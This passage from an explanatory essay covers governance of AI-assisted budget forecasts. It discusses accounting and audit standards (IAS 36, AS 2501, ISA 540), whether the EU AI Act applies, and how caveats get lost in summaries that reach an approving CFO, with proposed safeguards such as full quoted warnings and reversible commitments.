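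IAS 36 also requires management to examine why earlier cash forecasts differed from the results. A company that has kept each baseline, adjustment and final number can do this properly. Zillow's write-down of its homes followed from a change in its forecasts, with a total of up to $569 million according to the 2024 court order.

Forecasts matter even more to the going-concern assessment, in which management judges whether the company can keep operating. US rules require management to look one year beyond the date it issues the accounts, while international rules require at least one year from the end of the reporting period. If a lender can demand repayment when quarterly revenue falls below $100 million, the analyst's forecast of $104 million meets the loan condition but the AI's baseline of $98 million does not, so the assessment depends on one customer's promise.

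Auditors must test important estimates that rely on the budget, but they don't have to audit the whole budget. Under the American standard AS 2501 and the international standard ISA 540, they can test how the company made the estimate, produce their own estimate, or compare the company's figure with later events. When they test the company's method, they examine the data and the main assumptions and look for signs of management bias. They also review how earlier estimates turned out.

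These requirements also apply to AI-assisted estimates. An assumption isn't reasonable just because a model produced it, so the auditor will need the records that the finance team kept during its own review. A chatbot that gives a different number each time is a particular problem, which the team can reduce by moving the calculation into a spreadsheet that the auditor can rerun.

Regulators have published little on how audit clients use AI in their estimates. The FRC's June 2025 guidance on AI in audit mainly concerns tools that auditors use themselves. Its most relevant suggestion for a company's own forecasts is that controls over AI may be material, which leaves the choice of controls to the board.

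### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, but its list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary internal forecasting. The list covers uses that can seriously affect people, such as hiring, assessing individuals' creditworthiness and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. An AI that forecasts total payroll would normally fall outside the list, but one that evaluates individual employees to decide whose jobs to cut could fall within it, even if the company calls it a budgeting tool.

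The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on these listed uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. With either date, the act does not require human oversight of ordinary forecasting.

A more general duty does apply to finance teams. Since 2 February 2025, organisations that use AI have had to take steps to ensure that their staff understand it well enough, whatever the level of risk. For an approver, that presumably includes knowing what kinds of error the forecasting tool makes. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would soften this duty too.

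### Does a named approver become a scapegoat?

Naming one approver can make her responsible for a number she had no real chance to change. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human takes the blame for a system that others control, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An approver who receives 400 budget lines an hour before the deadline has nine seconds for each. If one proves wrong, her signature is on it, while the people who chose the tool and set the deadline may go unnoticed.

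The CFO may also lack information, even if everybody before her did their job competently. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls one cause of this "qualification attrition", the gradual loss of the conditions and doubts attached to an analysis. An analyst might write, "Revenue will be $104 million if the promised order arrives, but there is no contract." An AI summary shortens this to "Revenue should reach $104 million, supported by a large order." The slide that reaches the CFO shows only "$104 million". Each version is a fair summary of the one before, but the CFO can no longer see that the forecast depends on an order without a contract.

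Hill's argument is theoretical, and he presents no data. He proposes an experiment that would keep the analysis the same and vary whether its warnings reached the person approving it. It could show whether lost warnings do more harm than ordinary mistakes in the analysis. People dropped warnings from summaries long before AI, so the experiment would need to include reports that people summarised by hand.

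The best reply to the scapegoat objection is to keep the named approver and give her the time, knowledge and power to do the job. Dropping the role would bring back the problem in the West Coast rail competition, where nobody was in charge throughout. Hill argues that adding a nominal approval does less good than giving the approver the reasons behind a decision and real power to change, limit or refuse it. The EU's AI Act similarly requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

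For the $104 million forecast, the CFO could receive one page two days before the deadline, listing the most important assumptions, the evidence for each and any remaining objections. The page should quote the analyst's warning about the missing contract in full, so that it is not lost in a summary. Sending her every detail would not help, because she would have to rely on a summary again.

The company also needs a fallback in case she rejects the forecast. If rejecting it would leave the company without a budget on Monday, she will almost certainly accept it. The company could agree in advance to use the last approved forecast, or the unadjusted baseline, until the team has answered her objection. Otherwise, she is in much the same position as the German loan officers who had to answer for AI decisions they couldn't override.

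Sometimes nobody can give the approver enough information in time. Hill suggests that making the commitment smaller or easier to reverse may then be more defensible than producing more documents. The CFO could approve the hiring that $98 million of revenue would support and release the rest of the money when the customer signs. She would still answer for the decision, but a broken promise would cost the company much less.

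These arrangements depend on senior managers who want to hear objections. Hill acknowledges that executives can suppress challenges and use a review to justify a decision they have already made. The company's rules should also specify who is responsible for the approver's working conditions. If the chief executive cuts the review from two days to one hour, the record should show this, and he should answer for it.
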